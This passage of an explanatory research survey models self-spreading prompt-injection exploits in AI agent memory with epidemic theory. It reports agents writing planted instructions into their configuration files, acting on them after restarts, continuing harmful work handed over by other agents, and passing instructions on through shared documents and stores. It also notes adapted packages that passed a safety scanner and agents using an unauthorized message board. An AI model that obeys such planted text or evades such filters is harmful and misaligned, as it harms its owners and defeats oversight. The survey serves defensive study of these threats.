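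When there are not enough resources to eliminate the infection, proportional rates are no longer the best choice. Qu, Hanjalic and Wang (2014), in *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks*, simulated SIS on networks of 1,000 nodes with γ = 2.5 and an infection rate of 1. They kept the average recovery rate fixed and made each node's rate proportional to k^α. On undirected networks, these values of α left the fewest nodes infected:

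| Average recovery rate | Best α |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 2.75 to 4 | 1 |

When the budget is small, giving too much of it to the hubs leaves the other nodes infected for so long that total infection rises. On directed networks, the best allocation at the lowest budgets favoured nodes with many outgoing links, regardless of how many incoming links they had.

Qu and colleagues also checked whether the largest eigenvalue of the mean-field equations predicts the infected share. With a large budget, the value of α that gave a lower eigenvalue also gave fewer infections, but with smaller budgets, minimizing the eigenvalue did not minimize the number of infected nodes.

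## Experiments on how long exploits persist in agent memory

The epidemic models assume that infected nodes recover, and differ only in what happens afterwards. Researchers first have to find out whether AI agents recover at all. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as those for reading files, sending messages or running programs. Many agents keep text from one session to the next, so a malicious instruction stored today can still affect an agent's work weeks later. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often agents store such instructions, act on them, pass them on and lose them.

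### How stored text acts again

A language model starts each session without any record of earlier ones. The software around it supplies saved text, usually from one or more of these sources:

- Configuration files, which the software loads in full at the start of every session. In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, one file describes the agent's character and another its working rules.
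- Memory files, which contain the agent's own notes. Some programs load them automatically, while in others the agent has to open them.
- Retrieval stores, which hold many short entries. The software searches them for entries related to the current task and shows the results to the model.

An instruction in a configuration file can affect every session, but one in a retrieval store affects a session only when a search returns it. In either case, the model may treat the text as a legitimate instruction from its owner. If the model then copies the instruction into a message or a shared document, another agent may read and store it.

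The epidemic models have a single infected state, but an agent can store an instruction without acting on it, and can pass it on without carrying out the harmful part.

### Persistence across restarts

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in 2,250 trials on OpenClaw. They ran 50 trials for each combination of five language models, three routes of infection (a web page, an add-on package or a direct message) and three harmful actions. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the text in its configuration file, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 84%. Agents running Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, stored the text in 65% of trials, acted on it in 48% and passed it on in 55%, so in some trials they spread it without carrying out the harmful action.

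In a further 90 trials, ten for each combination of route and action, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times. The text was still in the configuration file after the fifth restart in all 90 trials. On average, the agents acted on it after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. An agent can behave normally after a restart while still carrying the instruction, so anyone who tested only its behaviour would wrongly count it as recovered.

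This puts the rate of spontaneous recovery close to zero, but only over five restarts and without any clean-up. Even if the trials were independent, a result of 90 out of 90 would be compatible with a 3% chance of losing the text over five restarts. The persistence trials also appear to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. The result can't be converted into a recovery rate per day because the trials counted restarts rather than time.

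Instructions in retrieval stores often lose their effect over time. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 task sequences, placing one malicious text in an early session and following the agent through later tasks. In sequences of up to 60 tasks from mixed fields, agents using four of the five systems followed the instruction less often as the sequence went on. The agent using the fifth, Letta, which always keeps some memories in the agent's context, continued to follow it in about 15% of tasks.

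Harmless memories also weakened the effect. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta retrieved the malicious text in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%, and the agent never acted on it. But an entry may remain in the store even when a search does not return it, so less frequent retrieval does not necessarily mean the agent has recovered.

### Adoption after exposure

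Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested how readily an agent continues harmful work that another agent has begun. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, comes from a security laboratory at the technology company Tencent and has 20 scenarios. In each, the agent received a normal task, a direct harmful request or an unfinished work history in which the harmful action was already prepared. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue. The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action:

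| Model | Normal task | Direct request | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, one per scenario. For Qwen, the results for a direct request and for exposure differ by a single scenario. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, so the benchmark cannot measure how rarely agents start harmful work on their own. The gap between normal tasks and exposure is still too large to be due to chance.

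A model with weakened safeguards wrote the artificial work histories, which may be more persuasive than the messages agents normally exchange. The benchmark measures whether an agent acts harmfully within one session, but not whether it stores the instruction or passes it on. A harmless outcome also does not mean that the agent resisted. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 runs, but all 60 either timed out or ended without resolving the task.

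Adoption also requires contact, and agents may be connected in ways nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments used to test agents. In one, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network.

Repeated attempts in the AgentWorm trials infected fewer agents than the epidemic models would predict. These models treat every contact with a susceptible node as a new chance of infection with the same probability. At least 48% of agents running GLM-5 stored the text at the first attempt, so three independent attempts would have infected at least 86%, but only 64% had stored it after up to three attempts. Much of the difference probably arises because success depends on the route of infection, and repeating a route that an agent resists adds little. Add-on packages succeeded in 90% of trials with this model, and the other two routes in 39%.

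### Identity files and warnings

Where an agent stores an instruction affects how well it spreads. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Of the agents infected with an instruction to perform some action, 88% stored it in their identity file, which the software loads at the start of each session.

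Agents with the instruction in their identity file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents with it in another file. The difference arose mainly because infected agents failed to pass the instruction on, rather than because the agents they met resisted it. This failure occurred in 68% of meetings when the instruction was in another file, often because the infected agent overlooked or dismissed it, and in 23% when it was in the identity file. If every infected agent transmitted in 55% of meetings, the infection would grow once each met about two new agents, compared with about six at a rate of 17%.

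Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's identity file gave nearly complete protection. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop texts that could overcome it. This resembles vaccination, because the agent is protected before its first exposure.

Warned agents sometimes also persuaded infected ones to remove the instruction. SIS, SIR and SIRS do not include this effect, because neighbours in these models can cause infection but cannot influence recovery. One cured agent wrote itself a note not to blindly follow instructions in its own files. Such a note might make the agent immune, but Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report exposing cured agents again.

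The infection rates were measured under conditions that favoured spread. The researchers had selected the texts over many rounds for their ability to spread, and most agents had no other work to do. Giving them coding tasks reduced transmission, largely because infected agents became distracted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same methods did not produce lasting spread on a local imitation of a social network, and the researchers found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

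### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the closest experiment to a population study. Each simulated user had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could affect one another only through documents their users exchanged. The main tests used four language models in 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each. Every simulation started with one malicious document and ran twice per model.

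An assistant that read an infected document adopted its goal in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in all cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main limit on spread was how often uninfected assistants encountered the instruction, which was in only 18% to 55% of the documents they read.

In 12 larger simulations with 30 assistants and three malicious documents, the infection reached 60% to 100% of the assistants. Assistants infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Transmission was uneven, with 53% of infected assistants infecting nobody and the most active 20% causing 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its simulation, and so acted as a hub. But a network of 30 assistants is too small to locate an epidemic threshold.

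Documents can also spread the infection long after an agent has written them. In one simulation, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, including onward transmission, accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because the next infected document could reinfect the assistant. This is plausible, but the main experiments included no resets. They also relied on an attacker-controlled outside service to keep the text intact, so the rates may not hold where agents cannot access unknown services.

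### Deleting an entry

Cleaning an agent's memory can mean deleting the malicious entry, correcting the agent's behaviour while the entry remains, or deleting the entry and all copies derived from it. The agent may appear to have recovered after any of these, but its risk of relapse depends on which was done.

Deleting a malicious entry from an agent's memory usually works if no copies exist. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the entry and repeated the task. At each of three difficulty levels, more than 90% of the responses that had followed the malicious instruction were clean on the repeat.

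The harder problem is finding the right entry. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model, running each case once per combination. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent then received a neutral request to repair its memory, which did not identify the malicious content. On average across the 24 combinations, the results in the infected cases were:

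| Result of the repair | Share of infected cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious content removed or neutralized | 86.3% |
| All required harmless memories kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

The first figure is the nearest available estimate of the chance that one clean-up succeeds. About one agent in seven remained infected, and many successful clean-ups also destroyed useful memories. The results depended heavily on the software. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, the agent removed the infection and kept its useful memories in 93% of cases in the agent program OpenClaw, but in only 24% in Hermes, another such program.

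Chen and colleagues tested repair immediately after infection, on a separate copy of the memory that the agent had not used for further tasks. The malicious content therefore had little chance to generate new entries, and the test did not show whether it returned later. A language model judged most outcomes and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

### Correcting behaviour without deleting the entry

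Telling an agent that it has made a mistake may change its next action but leave the stored instruction in place. In *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents had a stored preference for a risky tool over a safe one. After the agents used the risky tool, the researchers corrected them in words and gave them further tasks. With three language models and 36 tools in each of two agent frameworks, the agents went back to the risky tool in every trial. Agents with no malicious memory never chose it.

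The correction and the later tasks took place in one continuous session, so the earlier conversation may have contributed to the relapse. But memory alone was enough to cause the behaviour. When Xu and colleagues cleared the conversation before each task, the stored preference still determined the choice of tool in 97% to 100% of trials.

Asking the agent to forget is often no more effective. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports that such a request changes nothing in most memory systems. The simplest systems store the request as another entry, next to the information it was supposed to remove. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language models can claim to have forgotten information they still have. Both studies concern information that users want deleted, not exploits, but the same failure would leave a malicious instruction in place.

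### Removing derived copies

Agents also write new memories based on old ones. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 derived entries from 2,795 messages. Deleting a message leaves the entries derived from it unchanged. One version of the memory software Mem0 saves the text of a deleted memory in its history table.

MemoryDojo shows how often such copies matter for a malicious instruction. Whenever a later task retrieved the instruction, Yang and colleagues checked whether it came from the original entry, a derived copy or both. These are the results for 93 task sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna, using texts optimized for each memory system:

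| Memory system | Original only | Derived copy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.6% |
| Graphiti | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Letta | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% |
| Mem0 | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% |
| Memora | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |

A derived copy was present in 37% to 63% of these retrievals, and in 18% to 40% when the texts had not been optimized. In those cases, deleting only the original entry just before the retrieval would have left at least one copy available. But the researchers did not delete anything, and an early deletion would have prevented some copies from being made, so these percentages are not relapse rates.

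Privacy research suggests that removing copies in stages helps but may not remove everything. *MemCut* (2026) measured how often related memories still revealed a deleted fact. For one type of fact in the MemoryBank system, the rate fell from 85% before deletion to 53%, 32% and 24% over successive stages of clean-up.

Removing every derived entry can also erase much of an agent's memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test on ten long conversations in which forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of derived memories if the agent had summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had summarized four messages at a time. Long summaries combine many messages, so one bad message can affect a large part of the memory.

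Records of where each entry came from make it easier to find the copies. *memorywire* (2026) tested several ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 malicious entries. Methods scored higher for removing these entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the malicious content from returning. Using each entry's origin worked best. Software that checked only for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because the malicious entries looked like ordinary facts.

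### Clean-up and reinfection in a population

None of these experiments, the latest from November 2026, follows a large population of agents through repeated infection, clean-up and reinfection. The simulations with 30 assistants measured spread without clean-up, and the repair tests cleaned individual agents but did not expose them again. Zhang and colleagues projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, but assumed the clean-up rate instead of measuring it. Wu and colleagues also included recovery in their epidemic equations but had no data to estimate it.

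Field data are also missing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, found no long-term case study of agents in everyday use. Researchers therefore do not know how long a typical infection lasts before an owner notices it, or how often cleaned agents encounter the same instruction again. Without the duration, they cannot convert the measured adoption rates into the infection rate λ, the ratio of transmission to recovery.

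## Which model fits an exploit stored in agent memory

Whether an agent can catch the same exploit twice depends mainly on how its owner removed it the first time. Deleting the malicious entry ends the infection, but the agent can be reinfected unless the owner also closes the route the entry came through. The same exploit can therefore follow SIS on one platform and SIR on another.

### Matching the model to the remedy

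| What the owner does | Agent afterwards | Model | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Infected for good | SI | No agent loses the text over a long period |
| Deletes the text but leaves the weakness | As susceptible as before | SIS | Cleaned agents adopt the text as often as agents that never had it |
| Closes the weakness for good | Immune | SIR | Cleaned agents never adopt the text again |
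| Adds protection that lapses or that variants evade | Immune for a time | SIRS | Every exposure fails at first, then exposures succeed at the normal rate |
| Adds resistance that is partial and fades | Less susceptible | Gradual immunity | Each exposure has a reduced chance of success, which rises with time |

The SI model has infection but no recovery. It has no threshold, because every agent on a connected network eventually becomes infected, however slow the transmission. Since the text survived every restart in the AgentWorm trials, SI is the natural starting point for configuration files that nobody inspects. If owners delete the text but change nothing else, the model becomes SIS.

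A lasting fix has to stop the agent from storing the text. Zhang and colleagues tested sandbox isolation, in which the agent's tools run in a temporary container and the software discards any changed files when the session ends. With this setting on, the text never reached the permanent configuration file. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files they could read had it on. If an agent already carries the text, it would also have to be removed, after which SIR applies as long as the setting stays on.

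Blocking the harmful action is not enough to stop the text from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that agents could run, the harmful commands always failed, but agents still stored the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%.

Agents protected by a filter can lose that protection when an exploit changes. The agent program Hermes scans add-on packages before installing them. Its scanner blocked the original malicious packages every time, but adapted versions all passed, and 57% of 60 trials with them succeeded. A new variant makes every agent with the same scanner susceptible at once, whereas nodes in SIRS lose immunity at separate random times. If successful variants are rare, a series of separate SIR outbreaks is therefore a better description. SIRS suits protection that lapses agent by agent, for example when an update resets one owner's security settings.

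Written warnings give partial resistance. The most specific warning that Zhang and colleagues tried told agents not to change their own configuration files at the request of outsiders, and it lowered the exploit's success rate from 65% to 37%. If such resistance never fades, the model is SIS with a lower infection rate. Gradual immunity applies only if the resistance starts high and then declines.

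### Telling the models apart by experiment

The most direct test would be to clean infected agents and expose them to the same text again after different delays, alongside agents that had never been infected. Each agent needs several exposures, because a single one cannot distinguish SIRS from gradual immunity. *Gradually Declining Immunity Retains the Exponential Duration of Immunity-Free Diffusion* gives both models the same average immunity at every moment, so the first exposure succeeds equally often in both. Suppose that average is 50% and that unprotected agents always adopt the text. Under SIRS, half the agents are fully immune, so ten exposures in quick succession infect only the other half. Under gradual immunity, every agent has a 50% chance of blocking each exposure, so ten exposures infect 99.9% of agents. Some agents adopt a text less readily than others and can look fully immune,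 so the never-infected agents need the same repeated exposures for comparison.

Counting infections over time is less informative. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a language model controlled 24 simulated people leaving a building, one of whom started in a panic. Averaged over 20 runs, the alarmed share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at about 22%. SIS fitted this curve with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points. The error for SIR was larger, at 12.8 points, because the infected share in SIR has to fall to zero.

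The comparison left out SIRS, which also has a lasting level of infection. Let R₀ be the average number of infections that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. In a population that mixes at random, the infected share settles at

1 − 1/R₀ in SIS and (1 − 1/R₀) · ω/(1 + ω) in SIRS.

A level of 22% fits both SIS at R₀ = 1.28 and SIRS at ω = 1 and R₀ = 1.79. With constant rates, SIRS can rise far above its final level and then fall back to it, as the alarm did, but SIS cannot. However, the alarm probably fell because the agents reached a safe area, which changed the conditions. The final level in single runs ranged from 0 to 76%, so one outbreak would be very weak evidence about which model fits.

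### AgentWorm's projection

Zhang and colleagues used SIS to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent meets k = 5 others and infects each susceptible one with probability p = 0.63, the success rate in their trials. Owners clean a share c of infected agents per cycle. The projection turns these numbers into continuous rates of infection and recovery,

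β = ln(1 + kp) and g = −ln(1 − c),

and the infected share settles at 1 − g/β.

Here kp is 3.15 and β is 1.42. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, g is 0.051 and the infected share is 96%, or about 38,600 agents. If they clean 50%, g is 0.69 and the share is 51%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent clean-up cannot prevent widespread infection by itself. According to their formula, however, the infection dies out once c exceeds 1 − 1/(1 + kp), which is 76% per cycle.

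The 63% counts only trials in which the agent also carried out the harmful action, but the text can spread without that action. Averaged over the five models, agents passed the text on in 73% of trials. Using 73% instead raises the projections only to 97% for 5% clean-up and 55% for 50% clean-up. Partial resistance barely lowers the projection when clean-up is slow. With the warning that cut success to 37%, the projection is still 95% for 5% clean-up but falls to 34% for 50% clean-up.

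The projection also assumes that copies stay as infectious as the original. In chains of up to five agents, text that agents copied directly became vaguer from one agent to the next, and the average chain length was 3.0. The average was 4.1 for infections that spread through a fixed web page and 4.8 for those that spread through a fixed package.

The model's main simplification is what Zhang and colleagues call a homogeneous network, in which every agent has the same number of contacts. The equation contains only the total number infected, so it cannot represent a hub. This hardly matters with 63% success and 5% clean-up, because λ is then roughly 13 and five contacts are far more than enough to sustain the infection. Hubs become important when adoption is rare or clean-up is fast enough that ordinary agents cannot sustain the infection. With 50% clean-up, for example, a success rate of about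 5% per contact gives λ = 0.1.

### Tencent's equations for agent sessions

The epidemic model of Wu and colleagues at Tencent allows agents to differ. It tracks individual sessions, so the same language model can be infected in one conversation and healthy in another. Each session is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed session has received the harmful text but has not yet acted on it or passed it on. Recovered sessions include isolated and reset ones, and a reset can make a session susceptible again. This makes the model close to SIRS with an added exposed state, and to SIS if recovered sessions become susceptible again immediately.

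Wu and colleagues calculate the threshold from a next-generation matrix K. For two types of session, a and b, the entry K_ba is the expected number of type-b sessions that one infected type-a session infects:

K_ba = (rate of sending text from a to b) × (probability that b adopts it) / (recovery rate of a).

R₀ is the largest eigenvalue of K. With a single type, it is the number of handoffs during one infection multiplied by the probability of adoption. At the adoption rates in RogueHandoff-20, R₀ reaches 1 at 2.5 handoffs per infected session for GLM-5.3-Flash (40% adoption) and 1.05 for Qwen3.8-27B (95%). These thresholds are rough because the benchmark counted harmful actions, not onward transmission. When R₀ is below 1, one infected session of a single type leads to an average of 1/(1 − R₀) infections, including itself, or five at R₀ = 0.8.

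The matrix matters most when types infect one another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example in which two classes are each below the threshold alone but have a combined R₀ of 1.092. Isolation and limits on persistence lower the combined R₀ to 0.381.

An eigenvalue above 1 indicates spread only if the matrix counts new infections. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how three agents shifted each other's preferences and put a 1 on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself. Those 1s keep the largest eigenvalue from falling below 1, even though the preferences faded along a chain of agents.

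The next-generation matrix K does not determine the choice between SIS, SIRS and SIR, because it does not contain the rate at which recovered sessions become susceptible again. The eigenvalue threshold of Prakash and colleagues has the same limitation. If every agent is its own type and all rates are equal, K is λ times the adjacency matrix and R₀ is λΛ₁, so hubs affect R₀.

### A hub with 400 contacts

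Suppose one agent exchanges messages in both directions with 400 others, every other agent has five contacts, and λ is 0.1. In a large population the average number of contacts is about five, so an equal-contact model gives R₀ = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and predicts quick extinction. For the hub and its contacts, λ²k is 0.01 × 400 = 4, which exceeds 1, so quenched mean-field theory predicts a lasting infection around the hub.

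In the exact SIS process, the infection around this hub is temporary. Jo's formula gives an average survival time of about 10 units, or around ten weeks if owners take a week on average to clean an infected agent.

The models differ in how likely the hub is to catch the infection again. If the hub has been infected for a long time, about 36 of its contacts are infected when its owner cleans it. Leaving out infections from the rest of the network, the probability that none of the 36 reinfects it is:

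| Model | Hub escapes reinfection |
|---|---|
| SIS | 3% |
| Gradual immunity, ω = 1 | 18% |
| SIRS, ω = 1 | 29% |
| SIRS, ω = 0.2 | 72% |
| SIR | 100% |

After an infection of typical length, fewer contacts are infected, so the hub escapes reinfection more often. In SIR, the hub infects 36 contacts on average, and each starts a short chain among ordinary agents. The outbreak reaches about 58 agents and then stops.

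When the hub has only 400 contacts, gradual immunity protects nearly as well as full immunity. The models differ greatly on a star only when the hub has thousands of contacts. The proof that SIRS has a zero threshold does not change this, because it concerns far larger networks.

Several linked hubs can sustain an infection that one hub alone cannot. In *The Contact Process on Periodic Trees*, Huang and Durrett (2019) studied an infinite tree in which each hub has n contacts, and each contact links it to another hub of the same size. For large n, the infection keeps returning to the same place if λ exceeds about √(log n/(2n)). This threshold is 0.087 for n = 400, so a network of such hubs could probably sustain an SIS infection at λ = 0.1. Researchers therefore need to know how many agents the large hubs share, as well as how large the hubs are.

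### Links without a return path

A hub's contacts can reinfect it only if it reads text from them. An agent that sends a newsletter to 400 others and reads nothing they write may infect 36 of them, but none can infect it directly. On this one-way star, all the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix are zero, and even an SIS infection ends after one step.

Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, calculated the mean-field SIS threshold for large random networks with one-way links. If all links transmit at the same rate, the threshold is

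λ = 1/c,

where c is the average number of outgoing links. With c = 5 it is 0.2, whether or not the network has hubs. In their networks, a node's number of incoming links is independent of its number of outgoing links, so an agent that sends to many others does not usually receive from many. If the same agents have many links of both kinds, more routes pass through them and the threshold is lower.

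Real networks mix one-way and two-way links. *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (2013) found that Λ₁ falls as the share of one-way links rises, which raises the lower bound on the SIS threshold. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that only 19.7% of reply links on Moltbook, the social network for agents, ran in both directions. Half of the agents replied to at most one other agent, while a few replied to very many.

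If only 19.7% of the 400 contacts in the example could return the infection, the hub would have 79 two-way contacts, and λ²k would be 0.79, too low to meet the mean-field condition. However, replies are an imperfect guide to who can infect whom. A reply suggests that its writer read the original post, but the post's author may also read the reply, so a link that is one-way in the data may carry malicious text in both directions. Logs of what each agent loads would be better evidence than a map of replies.

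### A fixed message budget

The hub calculation also assumes that an agent with 400 contacts sends 80 times as many messages as one with five. An agent with a limit on its messages has to divide them among its contacts. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove that the mean-field threshold then does not depend on the network. If every infected agent exposes others b times in total, and each exposure succeeds with probability q, then

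R₀ = qb

on every network in which each agent has at least one outgoing link.

To prove this, we divide each entry of the adjacency matrix by the sender's number of outgoing links. Each sender's entries then add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 for any network. Multiplying the matrix by qb gives the result.

In the example, an ordinary agent has five contacts at λ = 0.1, so qb is 0.5. A hub with the same budget transmits to each of its 400 contacts at a rate of 0.00125. The expected number of return transmissions falls from 4 to 0.05 (400 × 0.00125 × 0.1), so the hub no longer sustains the exploit.

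Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) had found the same contrast for SIS in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*. The critical transmission probability equals the recovery probability on any network if an infected node contacts one neighbour per time step, but depends on Λ₁ if it contacts all of them. Between these extremes, the threshold depends on the number of contacts per step. On a network of 3,618 airports, nodes had to make about a thousand contact attempts per step before the infection behaved as if they contacted every neighbour.

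The theorem covers only the mean-field threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with a fixed budget and R₀ = 1.2, and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents became infected. The probability of an outbreak still ranged from 16% to 28%, depending on how many links each agent had.

When the number of exposures per link is fixed, adding links does increase spread. Niu and colleagues tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 and planted a false claim in one of them. As they raised the number of links per agent from two to five, the average number of neighbours that accepted the claim rose from 0.67 to 1.67. The share of exposed neighbours that accepted it stayed at one third. The copies followed reliability scores that the researchers showed them, so the test confirms the effect of more exposures but does not estimate a natural adoption rate.

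The right assumption depends on how agents communicate. The AgentWorm text includes a command for an infected agent to attach the instruction to its replies in shared channels, where one message reaches every member. The same message causes more exposures in a larger channel, so the hub calculation applies. An agent that writes to each contact separately under a limit on messages or computing costs is closer to the theorem. The threshold is also independent of the network if every agent reads a fixed number of messages, however many others send them, because the entries for each reader then add up to the same total. Researchers can check which case applies by measuring whether the number of messages read per link falls as agents gain contacts.

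### Shared stores

When many agents read from and write to a shared memory, document folder or message board, that store acts as a hub with two-way links. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board used by OpenAI agents. A store can also connect agents that never run at the same time. It may still hold a malicious text after every agent has recovered, so the outbreak may not be over even when no agents are infected.

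Epidemiologists have a similar problem with contaminated water. In the SIWS model, people can contaminate a shared resource and catch the infection from it. *Networked Multi-Virus Spread with a Shared Resource* (2020) extends this model to several competing viruses. *Multi-Layer SIS Model with an Infrastructure Network* (2021) shows that adding a network of shared resources raises the reproduction number above its value for direct contacts alone. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) also covers SIWR, the version with immunity.

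The simplest case has one store, k agents and no direct contact between them. Let each infected agent contaminate the store at rate u, let the contaminated store infect each susceptible agent at rate v, and let the store's owner clean it at rate c. Agents recover at rate 1. The linearized mean-field equations predict that the infection grows if

kuv/c > 1.

With k = 400 and u = v = 0.1, the left side is 4/c. This equals 4, the same as for the hub, if the owner cleans the store as often as agents recover. Cleaning the store more than four times as often as agents recover brings the infection below the threshold without changing the 400 agents.

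An agent can write a text back to a store after it has been deleted, so the store follows SIS even if the agents gain immunity. Lam and colleagues proved that immunity shortens an infection on a star mainly by protecting the centre. If the centre is a store without this protection, an infection could last far longer than SIRS predicts for a hub that is an agent. A filter that checks every new entry would protect the store.

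Other sources, such as a web page that only the attacker can edit, act as an outside reservoir that infects agents without being infected by them. Suppose a page infects each susceptible agent at 0.05 times the recovery rate, and recovered agents become susceptible again, as in SIS. Without transmission between agents, 4.8% of them are infected at equilibrium. If agents also infect one another with R₀ = 0.5, the share rises to 8.4%, although transmission between agents could not sustain an infection on its own.

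A steady level of infection therefore does not prove that λ is above the epidemic threshold. Blocking the outside source and checking whether new infections continue would test whether it is. In AgentWorm's web route, infected agents send others a link to one page that the attacker controls. Taking down that page would end new infections by this route, but agents that had already stored the text would stay infected until somebody cleaned them.
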